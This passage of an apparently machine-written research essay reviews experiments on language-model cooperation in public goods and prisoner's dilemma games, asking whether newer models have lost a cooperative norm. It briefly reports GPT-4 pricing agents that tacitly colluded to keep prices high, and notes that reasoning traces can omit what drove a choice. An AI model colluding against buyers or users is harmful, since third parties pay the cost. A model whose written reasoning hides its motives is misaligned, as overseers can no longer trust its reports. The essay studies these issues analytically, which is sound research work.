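| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 45.5 | 43.5 |
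| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 43.2 | 39.8 |

Every chat model contributed more on average than every reasoning model, but only some reasoning models became the free-riders that the paper's subtitle describes. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about half its tokens, and one agent at medium effort gave exactly 10 in all 15 rounds, citing the group's established pattern. Higher reasoning effort also went with higher contributions in o3-mini, which is evidence against the idea that more reasoning means less giving. The evidence is weak because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each of o1-preview and of o3-mini at high effort.

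The last two columns show that earnings depended on punishment as well as contributions. GPT-4o mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned almost 7 tokens less because its agents punished one another. At high effort, o3-mini lost over 10 tokens a round to punishment and ended below the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

The option to punish normally raises contributions among people, but in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Seven of the eleven models ended the public goods game contributing more than at the start, and only one ended it contributing less.

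### Did free-riding pay once sanctions are counted?

When all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, a player who withholds 20 tokens gains 15.4. If each of the other six spends one token to punish the free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. Rewards can have the same effect if each of the others gives 3 tokens to a full contributor and none to a free-rider. All the models used rewards more than punishments, unlike the people in the original experiment. Whether free-riding benefited a model depends on how closely those rewards followed contributions, which the ratio of punishments to rewards doesn't measure.

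Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues follow one o1-mini agent through a whole game. In round 1 it joined the sanctioning group, contributed 10 tokens, was heavily punished and finished the round at −10.71. In round 2 it moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing. A player who contributes nothing there gets at least 40 tokens whatever the others do, so the move was sensible after that first round.

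Free-riding was a worse choice for an agent once the others had left its group. Each group divides its own pool, so a player alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for every token contributed and can earn 52 tokens, as much as a member of a fully cooperative group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call universal free-riding the Nash equilibrium, which is true of a fixed group of seven but not of the game with two groups. If all seven are free-riding in one group, any of them can gain 12 tokens by moving to the empty group and contributing everything. If a second player then joins, both earn 52 if the newcomer also contributes everything, but the first player's earnings fall to 36, before any sanctions, if the newcomer free-rides.

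One o1-preview agent worked this out in round 14, although it added that contributing everything was best whatever the others did, which stops being true as soon as anyone else joins. o1-mini's consistent free-riding therefore lost it points whenever the other group was empty. Its play hurt the group, and over the whole experiment it earned 39.8 tokens a round, slightly less than the 40 it could have guaranteed by free-riding without sanctions from the start.

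Further single runs suggest that neither o1-mini nor Llama followed the incentives closely. When the multiplication factor rose from 1.6 to 2.5, contributors lost less on each token they gave, but o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Llama gave between 18.7 and 18.8 tokens whether the factor was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5. The models' written reasons also fit badly with a contrast between generous and calculating models. GPT-4o classified the reasons for each contribution, and 84 per cent of those from the increasingly cooperative models appealed to payoffs, compared with 51 per cent of those from o1-mini. The difference was larger for arguments about encouraging cooperation, which appeared in 92 per cent of the cooperative models' reasons and 28 per cent of o1-mini's.

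All the models in both reasoning studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. The studies are good evidence that some early reasoning models contributed less than their chat counterparts, but they don't show how current models behave.

### What changes when the prompt states a goal or a length

Neither study gave the models a goal, and adding one makes a large difference. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes a four-player game of ten periods, adapted from a well-known experiment with people. When the agents were told to maximise their final earnings, contributions stayed near zero, which left too little room to test rules that might reduce contributions. This free-riding is hard to call a lost norm, since the agents had been told to maximise earnings and the game rewards free-riding in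 any single period.

Knowing the game's length also affects cooperation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three players knew they would play ten rounds. Cooperation began at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and then declined, as it usually does among people.

### From lower group earnings to a wrong choice

Anyone who calls free-riding wrong because the group earned less is assuming that the model should have cared about the group's total. In Li and Shirado's game, a player who contributes loses 50 points, and the other three players gain 150 between them. Contributing one's own points is generous, but an agent spending a client's money would need some reason to think that the client wants to be generous or that the other players will repay the contribution.

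If one developer supplies every agent in a group and they all follow the same policy, the policy's average score is the group's average score. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, free-riding without sanctions earns 40 tokens per agent and full contribution earns 52. A developer choosing between these two policies should pick full contribution, even though each agent could gain on its own by breaking the policy.

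This argument is about ordinary consequences, because changing the policy really does change what every copy does. It also shows how many copies are needed. Suppose that k of the n players are copies and that the rest don't react. Switching all the copies from free-riding to contributing changes each copy's payoff, per point contributed, by

km − 1.

Each copy gives up 1 point and receives m from every copy, including itself. With Li and Shirado's m of 0.5, two copies break even and three or more gain. In a single group of seven with a factor of 1.6, at least five members must be copies for the copies to gain. A developer whose model is one of many in a market has no such reason to make it contribute unconditionally.

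Even with enough copies of a model, their users may have conflicting interests. Each user would like the other agents to contribute while their own free-rides. If another company offers a model that free-rides, users who care only about their own earnings will switch to it. In the single-round games that Tewolde and colleagues simulated, this kind of selection removed what little cooperation there was. Protecting the cooperative policy would require repeated play, enforceable agreements or some way for agents to recognise one another.

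### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier made people's ability to recognise one another's dispositions central to his account of morality. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest payoff. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return, even when defecting would earn more, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers do better if people can read dispositions well enough, because they then get chances to cooperate that straightforward maximisers are denied. He concluded that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, and then to act like one.

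"Well enough" has a definite meaning. Suppose that players meet for a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and that a share s of them are constrained maximisers. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for its own kind. A constrained maximiser then expects 1 + 2sp − (1 − s)q points and a straightforward one expects 1 + 4sq. Constraint does better when

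p/q > 2 + (1 − s)/(2s).

Correct recognition has to be more than 2.5 times as likely as a harmful mistake if half the population is constrained, and more than 6.5 times as likely if only a tenth is.

Critics have disputed Gauthier's inference that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit had already described a counterexample in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man facing an armed robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational even though his actions under its influence are not. By the same reasoning, it could be rational to become a constrained maximiser even though each act of cooperation in a single round remains a mistake. Binmore objected that players who can commit themselves to a disposition and display it are no longer playing the prisoner's dilemma, so Gauthier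 hadn't shown that cooperation is rational in that game.

Peter Danielson raised a different problem in *Artificial Morality* (1992), where he studied simple programs that could inspect one another. A constrained maximiser cooperates with unconditional cooperators, even though it could defect on them without losing anything. A program that cooperates only when it has to would earn more. If points are all that matter, Gauthier's argument therefore supports exploiting unconditional cooperators.

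The objection to acting on a disposition is weaker for a developer than for a person. Training sets a model's policy before it interacts with anyone, so the developer is choosing a disposition and can judge it by its overall results. Recognizing another model's disposition is a more practical difficulty, because a model's name is easy to attach to a message, easy to fake, and may not predict what the model will do.

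### Telling models that they are alike

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether models contribute differently when told they are playing against themselves. Two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, and knew the number of rounds. The prompts described the opponent either as another AI agent or as the model itself, although it was always a different model. When both players were told to maximise their own payoff, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each contributed about 3 points more, out of 10, if they were told the opponent was themselves. When both were told to put collective welfare first, the same description lowered GPT-4o's contribution by 2.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 0.4.

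These effects mostly shrank to below 1 point, and several changed direction, after Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the opponent's name each round. Results were also mixed when four copies of a model actually played together. With the collective instruction, Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies, while Llama 4 Maverick gave less with the selfish instruction. The opponent's identity seldom appeared in the models' reasoning. A shared name evidently does not reliably make copies cooperate.

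Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models to maximise their points in a single prisoner's dilemma and gave them a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own. Without that information, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, never cooperated at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at 80 per cent similarity, but went back to defecting at higher levels. Each result is based on only ten trials.

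Decision theorists have long disputed whether a points-maximiser should respond to this signal. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects. One player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so the theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy. Evidential decision theory also counts what an action indicates. If a copy will probably make the same choice, cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. This dispute matters for a copy deciding for itself, though a developer who sets a policy for many copies can ignore it.

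Kundu and colleagues describe the evidential reasoning with a number b, the chance that a similar player who was going to do the same as you would also change if you changed. In a public goods game, a player who stops contributing saves 1 − m and expects to lose m for each of the b(n − 1) others who stop too. Full contribution is therefore stable when

b ≥ (1 − m)/((n − 1)m).

This is the grim-trigger formula with similarity in place of the continuation probability. A copy's matching choice deters defection in a single round, much as a partner's later retaliation does in a repeated game. Kundu and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game that both have a threshold of 0.5. But the models cooperated much less in the public goods game, so their behaviour only partly follows the theory.

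The models also responded to similarity scores that carried no information. When Kundu and colleagues told them that a score came from coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B recognised that it was irrelevant, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 per cent. Cooperating because of a random number is a mistake for a points-maximiser under either decision theory, and it lets anyone who can invent a score exploit the model.

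The models' written reasoning suggests that concern for the group had little influence on their choices. At every level of similarity, they commonly cited individual payoff and rarely mentioned total welfare. As the similarity score rose, they appealed more often to superrationality, the idea that players who reason alike should choose as if for all of them. Superrational cooperation does not require a cooperative norm, so a model that only pursues points could defect against dissimilar players and cooperate with similar ones.

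### When cooperation harms people outside the game

Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against users or third parties. For example, suppose two sellers with no costs can each charge 3 or 4, and twelve buyers will pay either price but buy from the cheaper seller, dividing equally if the prices match. If both sellers charge 4, they earn 24 each, and if both charge 3, they earn 18 each. If only one charges 3, that seller earns 36 and the other earns nothing. For the sellers this is a prisoner's dilemma, and charging 4 is cooperation. But the extra 12 they earn together by cooperating comes entirely from the buyers, and if the higher price drove some buyers away, the total gain from trade would also fall.

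Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found this kind of cooperation between language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They had pricing agents built on GPT-4 compete in a simulated market and told them to seek long-run profit, but gave no instruction to collude. The agents couldn't talk to each other, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the prompt's wording affected how high prices went, and in their written plans the agents expressed concern about avoiding price wars. They played the repeated game well, because each gave up the short-term gain from undercutting to protect its later profits, but shoppers in such a market would be better off if the agents defected.

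The same problem affects how researchers score cooperation. Kundu and colleagues present the traveller's dilemma as a price contest between two sellers, and they count the outcome as fully cooperative when both charge the highest price.

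## What would show that a cooperative norm was lost

If a newer generation of models cooperates less than an older one, a lost norm is only one of many possible causes. Testing for a lost norm requires a definition that distinguishes norms from the other reasons a player might cooperate.

### What counts as a norm

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule for some type of situation that enough people in a population know and prefer to follow on two conditions. They must expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation), and they must believe that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). A norm can therefore exist among people who aren't following it because they expect everyone else to defect.

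In behavioural terms, a language model has a cooperative norm if it cooperates when both expectations hold and stops when either fails. At least four other things could produce the same cooperation in an ordinary experiment: concern for the partner's points, dislike of unequal outcomes, a habit of reciprocating that usually pays in long games, and a learned response to words such as "cooperate". The table shows how each should affect the model's response to a change in a known last round, if the model had been cooperating until then.

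| Source of the cooperation | The model learns that its partner will defect | It learns that nobody thinks it ought to cooperate | The partner's points benefit nobody | The choices get neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative norm | Stops | Stops | Depends on the rule | Continues, if it recognises the situation |
| Concern for the partner's points | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues |
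| Dislike of unequal outcomes | Stops | Continues | Probably stops | Continues |
| Habit of reciprocating | Continues until the partner defects | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Response to words | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops |

### Cooperating in the last round without a norm

Cooperation in a known last round isn't conclusive evidence of a norm, even though it always loses points. It can also be rational for a player who has no norm but cares about something besides its own points.

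Suppose the player values each of the partner's points at a fraction *a* of its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3a and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is at least as good when *a* is 2/3 or more. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5a and defecting 1 + a, so a weight of 1/4 is enough. At 2/3, then, cooperation becomes the dominant choice. (A player with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 would cooperate with defectors and defect on cooperators, which no norm of reciprocity recommends.)

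Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different preference in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). Their player loses α for every point it finishes behind the partner and β for every point it finishes ahead. Economists often call these envy and guilt. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 5 − 5β, so guilt of 0.4 is enough to make cooperation a best response. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting 1, so the player defects. When it is unsure, and puts the chance of cooperation at p, it should cooperate if

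p(5β − 2) ≥ (1 − p)(1 + 5α).

With guilt and envy both at 0.6, a player needs to put the probability that the other player will cooperate, p, at 80 per cent or more before cooperating is worthwhile. With guilt at exactly 0.4, the player has to be certain that the other will cooperate.

A player who feels guilt, as Fehr and Schmidt define it, is hard to distinguish from one who follows a norm, since both cooperate only with partners they expect to cooperate. Unlike norm-following, this guilt doesn't depend on what anybody thinks the player ought to do.

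### Are the points what the player wants?

Whether last-round cooperation is a mistake depends on what the points stand for. Binmore argued in *Playing Fair* (1994) that the payoffs in a game must include everything the player cares about, because they summarise what the player would choose. On this view, a rational player can't cooperate in a true single-round prisoner's dilemma. If it cooperates, the stated payoffs were wrong and it was playing a different game.

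In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen objected to inferring so much from people's choices. He distinguished sympathy, where another person's welfare affects one's own, from commitment, where a person does what seems right even though another option would leave them better off. Someone with a commitment might rank the four outcomes in the same order as the table of points and still cooperate.

If Binmore is right, a Claude model that cooperates in round 10, the last round, either has made an error or has utilities that differ from the points in its prompt, and a later model isn't more rational just because it defects there. Sen allows for a norm that limits how far a player pursues points without changing how much the player wants them. On either view, the experimenter still has to find out what would make the model stop cooperating. But when the user tells a model to maximise its points,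 that is the user's stated aim, and cooperating in the last round fails at the task, whatever the model's own utilities are, if it has any.

### The argument in four premises

To get from falling cooperation rates to a lost norm, one has to establish four things:

1. Earlier models cooperated because they had a cooperative norm.
2. Later models lack that norm.
3. The earlier and later models faced the same incentives, partners and prompts.
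4. Training caused the change.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument separately, but mostly on different models.

### Did earlier models follow a norm or react to words?

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models from 2024, each playing 50 rounds against a copy of itself. The prompt told the model to maximise its own total "over many rounds" without saying how many. It also named the prisoner's dilemma and stated that mutual defection is the equilibrium. When the models had to answer in one word, the three larger ones cooperated in every round of every run, while Llama-3-8B defected in almost every round.

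Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then removed the game's familiar features in steps. The table gives the average cooperation rate of one of the two players.

| Version of the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No mention of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral description, same payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
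| Neutral description, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Labels Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models kept cooperating until the labels Cooperate and Defect were changed to Circle and Square. Their cooperation rates then fell to around 50 per cent. Each average comes from only three to five runs, which varied a lot, and Qwen2.5-72B still cooperated in every round under the new labels when random sampling was switched off. But in six further dilemmas with randomly chosen payoffs and the same shape labels, the three models cooperated at most 39 per cent of the time.

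A drop in cooperation when the moves are renamed counts heavily against concern for the partner, who gets the same points under any label. It is weaker evidence against a norm, because norms apply to types of situation and people use words to work out which type they are in. Liberman, Samuels and Ross found in *The Name of the Game* (2004) that people cooperated far more in a dilemma called the Community Game than in the same dilemma called the Wall Street Game. A model with a norm might likewise fail to see that a move named Circle is the cooperative one. Asking the model which shape would leave both players better off if both chose it would test whether it understood this.

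The larger models' cooperation also depended on the partner, since they soon defected too when paired with Llama-3-8B. That is consistent with a cooperative norm, but also with tit-for-tat. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the full cooperation between larger models a failure to play the Nash equilibrium. This is correct for a single round but not necessarily for a long game with no stated end, so these models may have been playing well, though for a bad reason.

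The "cooperative override" in the title refers to what happens inside Llama-3-8B. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos estimated the probability of each of the two words at each of the model's 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" rose to 95 per cent in the late layers, then fell to 39 per cent at the final layer. They could also move the final choice from certain defection to 93 per cent cooperation by fixing the strength of a single pattern of internal activity. This pattern can therefore control the decision in one small model, but the experiment doesn't show that it is a norm. When they repeated the extraction on fresh prompts, they got a different pattern with a much weaker effect.

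They also claim that the size of the final layer's correction matches how much three of the models cooperate when they reason step by step. Their results contradict this, because Llama-3-70B had the highest final reading, at 82 per cent, but defected almost every time when it reasoned first.

The override was also present in the version of Llama-3-8B without instruction tuning, where it reached about 99 per cent and the final layer didn't reduce it. If other models are similar, some of the early cooperation came from the general text that models first learn to predict, and instruction tuning weakened it. That similarity is far from certain, because the comparison covers only one model and used an older version of the measuring procedure.

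However, the wording of the choices can't explain all of the earlier cooperation. When Pal and colleagues labelled the choices L and R, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 still cooperated in the first round of every trial. The claim that these models had a cooperative norm is unproven, but the label experiments don't refute it.

### A fall at OpenAI and a rise at Google

Affonso's comparison of 25 models from seven developers is the broadest evidence that later models have stopped cooperating. It covers 38 games. He classes ten of them as cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompts used pairs of neutral letters as labels, gave the number of rounds and the payoffs, and set no goal. Each model in the table faced the same range of opponents, made up of 16 language models (including a copy of itself) and a set of fixed strategies.

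| Model | Cooperation overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | 35.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |

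Affonso describes a 33-fold fall between OpenAI models, from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, but this compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. Between Mini models, the rate fell about eightfold, from 50.3 to 6.3 per cent.

Cooperation declined in two different steps. GPT-4.1 Mini responded to a partner's cooperation nearly as well as GPT-4o Mini had, and most of its decline came from forgiving less, so it could still have had a norm of conditional cooperation. GPT-5 Mini defected about nine times in ten even when its partner had just cooperated. Of all the results on newer models, this one looks most like the loss of a disposition to cooperate with cooperators.

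Constant defection could also come from a model that has worked backward from a known last round, or one that treats every round as the only one. These explanations would be easier to tell apart if constant defection clearly lost points here, but whether it does depends on the partners. Of the 13 programmed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, eight reward cooperation in some way. Constant defection scores best against several others, including those that always cooperate or choose at random, and the prompt didn't describe the mix of strategies.

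Cooperation rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over three generations of Google's Flash models, while it fell at OpenAI. If the fall at OpenAI proves that newer training removes a norm, then the rise at Google proves that its training added one. Model size matters too, since GPT-5.4, which is much larger than GPT-5 Mini, cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, though against different partners.

### How the comparison set affects the result

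Cheap and frontier models played against different partners, which is a serious problem for comparing them. The nine frontier models, which include Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The other 16 had five trials each and also played against models such as GPT-5 Nano, which defect against nearly everyone. A conditional cooperator will cooperate less with such partners even if it is just as willing to cooperate as a frontier model.

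Affonso reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time and the frontier Claude models 69.0 to 71.5 per cent, a gap he links to their greater capacity. But Haiku's partners had cooperated in half of the rounds it was responding to, compared with 72 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. If Haiku had met Opus's mix of moves and answered each as it actually did, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time after round 1 instead of 37. On that rough calculation, the partners account for nearly half of the gap. (Some of their moves were themselves reactions to the model, so the true share could be smaller.)

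The cooperation rate also averages over games in which cooperation means different things. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator earns 7 points, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would each get by always cooperating. In another of the ten games, players decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, and it isn't obvious which choice is cooperative.

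Cooperation rates also don't carry over well from one experiment to another, as GPT-4o's single-round results showed. Llama 3.3 70B always opened with cooperation in Pal and colleagues' trials, but it cooperated only 20 per cent of the time in Affonso's games, and more often after its partner had defected than after its partner had cooperated. Both experiments used neutral labels.

### Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro in round ten

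The models differ most in the last round. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 56 and 57 per cent of their final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, the last. Affonso interprets the Claude models' cooperation as a "terminal value", which they pursue for its own sake. He points out that their written reasons mention fairness and mutual benefit up to the end, but accepts that the Claude models may instead not be inclined to apply backward induction.

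The results fit a habit of reciprocating fairly well. Over the whole game, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a partner defected. If it followed the same rule in round 10, it would cooperate 57 per cent of the time if about 59 per cent of its partners had cooperated in round 9. The model may therefore have treated the last round like any other.

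Strong concern for the partner's points is less likely. If the model had given those points a weight of 2/3 or more, it would have cooperated in round 10 even with defectors, since retaliation serves no purpose by then. Guilt of at least 0.4 and a cooperative norm both remain possible. Splitting the round-10 choices by the partner's move in round 9 would help rule out altruism, but it wouldn't separate guilt, habit and norm.

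Gemini 3 Pro defected in round 10 of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated to the end. The newer model may have lost a cooperative norm, but the change is equally consistent with it having become better at tracking which round it is in. Last-round cooperation rose between Anthropic's models, from 32 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59 per cent in Sonnet 4.6, against the same kind of opponents.

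### The same model before and after training

Comparing checkpoints of one model is the best way to find out what training does, because the architecture and the original training text stay the same. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three checkpoints from each of seven open model families: the base model, a version trained on demonstrations of good answers, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Three or more copies of a checkpoint typically played together for 200 rounds. The prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and asked for the highest long-run payoff.

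When up to forty past rounds were visible, both later stages cooperated less on average than the base model in all six two-choice games. The gap was widest in a three-player donation game, where a player can pay a cost to benefit each of the others.

| Total benefit to others ÷ cost | Base model | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
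| 2.0 | 52.9% | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 1.4 | 53.7% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| 1.1 | 54.3% | 13.4% | 8.7% |

Under grim trigger, mutual giving is an equilibrium in this game when δ is at least c/2b. That threshold is 0.42 in the first row of the table and 0.91 in the last, so with a stated δ of 0.99, cooperation can be an equilibrium in every row. The later checkpoints earned less than half of the available points, but that alone doesn't make any single copy's choice a mistake.

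This is good evidence that training reduced cooperation, but poor evidence that it removed a norm, because the base models may not have had one. In the donation game, the base models gave about 54 per cent of the time whether the benefit was large or barely above the cost, which is hard to distinguish from random choice. In the other symmetric games, the later checkpoints tended to respond more to payoffs, as the first explanation of defection predicts.

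Most of the change also came early in post-training. Liu and colleagues studied what they call the memory curse, a drop in cooperation when models can see more past rounds. Extending the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 after training on demonstrations and 11 after the later reinforcement learning stage. The difference between 8 and 11 was too small to distinguish from chance. The most likely cause is therefore training on demonstrations, which chat models also go through, while any further effect of reinforcement learning is uncertain. In the one model family that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a later round of reinforcement learning for following instructions raised cooperation again.

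They also gave the checkpoints identical records of past play and told them either that the current round was the last or that the game would almost certainly continue. In the public goods game, average contributions were about the same in both cases, at 73.7 per cent in a final round and 73.2 per cent otherwise. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Evidently, a model can contribute in a stated last round because it ignores the statement, which is another reason to be careful with the Claude result.

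There is less evidence on reasoning training. DeepSeek built its chat model V3 and its reasoning model R1 on the same base. Li and Shirado found that R1 contributed less to a public good than V3. In Affonso's games, however, R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 (36.6 per cent against 31.0), mainly because it forgave more defections. Switching reasoning on in Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their cooperation rates by 2 points or less. This matches Tewolde and colleagues' finding for a newer Gemini, but it tests the use of reasoning, not the training that produced it.

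*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning on a collective reward, whose cooperation fell in one game for a reason that has little to do with selfishness. In a public goods game with punishment, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout. In the stag hunt, where a player can gamble on the partner's cooperation or take a smaller guaranteed payoff, the share who gambled fell steadily after step 100. The agents' reasoning increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, while openly self-interested language didn't increase. If that reasoning reflects how the agents chose, training had made them more cautious about their partners. Such agents may still have a cooperative norm and have lost only the expectation of cooperation that activates it.

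### What written reasoning can prove about motive

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined how far one can trust what a model writes before it chooses as evidence of its motive. The study used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, in 250 games against five kinds of programmed partner. The prompt gave a 70 per cent chance of another round, included up to ten past rounds and instructed the model to choose the action that best served its long-run interest. It didn't reveal the partner's strategy.

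The researchers interrupted the model after each sentence of its reasoning and measured which partner it thought it faced and which move it favoured. The model usually settled on a belief about its partner first and chose its move near the end. The researchers also deleted sentences one at a time, and some deletions changed what the model went on to predict. So at least some of the reasoning contributed to the decision, rather than being added after the model had made it.

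Reasoning traces are useful for finding mistakes. Against tit-for-tat, the probability that the model favoured the best move fell from 71 per cent before it reasoned to 35 per cent afterwards. It tended to mistake its partner's retaliation for constant defection, and then defected in reply. In 95 per cent of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying a tit-for-tat partner, it had identified the partner correctly earlier in the same trace. An observer who saw only the moves might have attributed the defection to selfishness or a lost norm rather than to this mistake.

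The same model correctly identified a partner that always cooperated, then defected against it in nearly every later round. A player with a norm of cooperating with cooperators shouldn't do that. But the model was instructed to serve its own long-run interest, which is an obvious alternative explanation, and without an earlier checkpoint for comparison we can't say that it ever had such a norm.

Traces are much less reliable as evidence of what didn't influence a choice. The researchers also used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce. In about 74 per cent of rounds, this method found words related to exploitation that never appeared in the written reasoning. For words related to punishment, the figure was 71 per cent. Fear of exploitation may therefore have played a part even when the trace doesn't mention it. But the internal words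 don't prove a motive either. A model reading about a dilemma may well represent the idea of exploitation because the text is about it, without the idea affecting its choice.

Counting words in the visible text, as Affonso did, is even weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 used "fairness" about 4.7 times per thousand words and GPT-5 Nano 0.2 times. A model that is going to cooperate tends to explain itself in cooperative terms, so the counts may add nothing to what its choices already show. A better test would remove every mention of fairness from a trace and check whether the choice changes. If it doesn't, the model's appeals to fairness probably did not cause the choice.

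### An experiment that could show the loss

These comparisons don't measure what the models expected. A direct test would compare two checkpoints of one model, from just before and just after its reasoning training. Researchers would put each in round 10 of a ten-round game with neutral labels, no stated goal and a partner who has cooperated nine times. Before each checkpoint chose a move, they would ask it which move earns it more and which pair of moves leaves both players better off. Correct answers would rule out the possibility that the model misread the game or didn't know it was in the last round.

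The experimenter would then vary the two expectations separately. Each prompt would say either that nearly all players in this position cooperate or that few do, and either that most players think it wrong to defect here or that hardly anyone does. A model that cooperates out of concern for its partner's points should do so in all four combinations, and one that cooperates to avoid guilt should do so whenever it is told that nearly all players cooperate. Of the three motives, only a norm would lead it to cooperate just when it is told both that nearly all players cooperate and that most think defection is wrong.

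Training would have removed a cooperative norm if the earlier checkpoint showed that pattern, the later one defected in all four combinations, and both had equal understanding of, and belief in, the prompt's statements.

Models may treat a statement about what people consider wrong as an instruction. A control could attribute the same opinions to players of an unrelated game. A model following a norm should ignore those opinions, while one responding to hints about what the experimenter wants would probably cooperate anyway.
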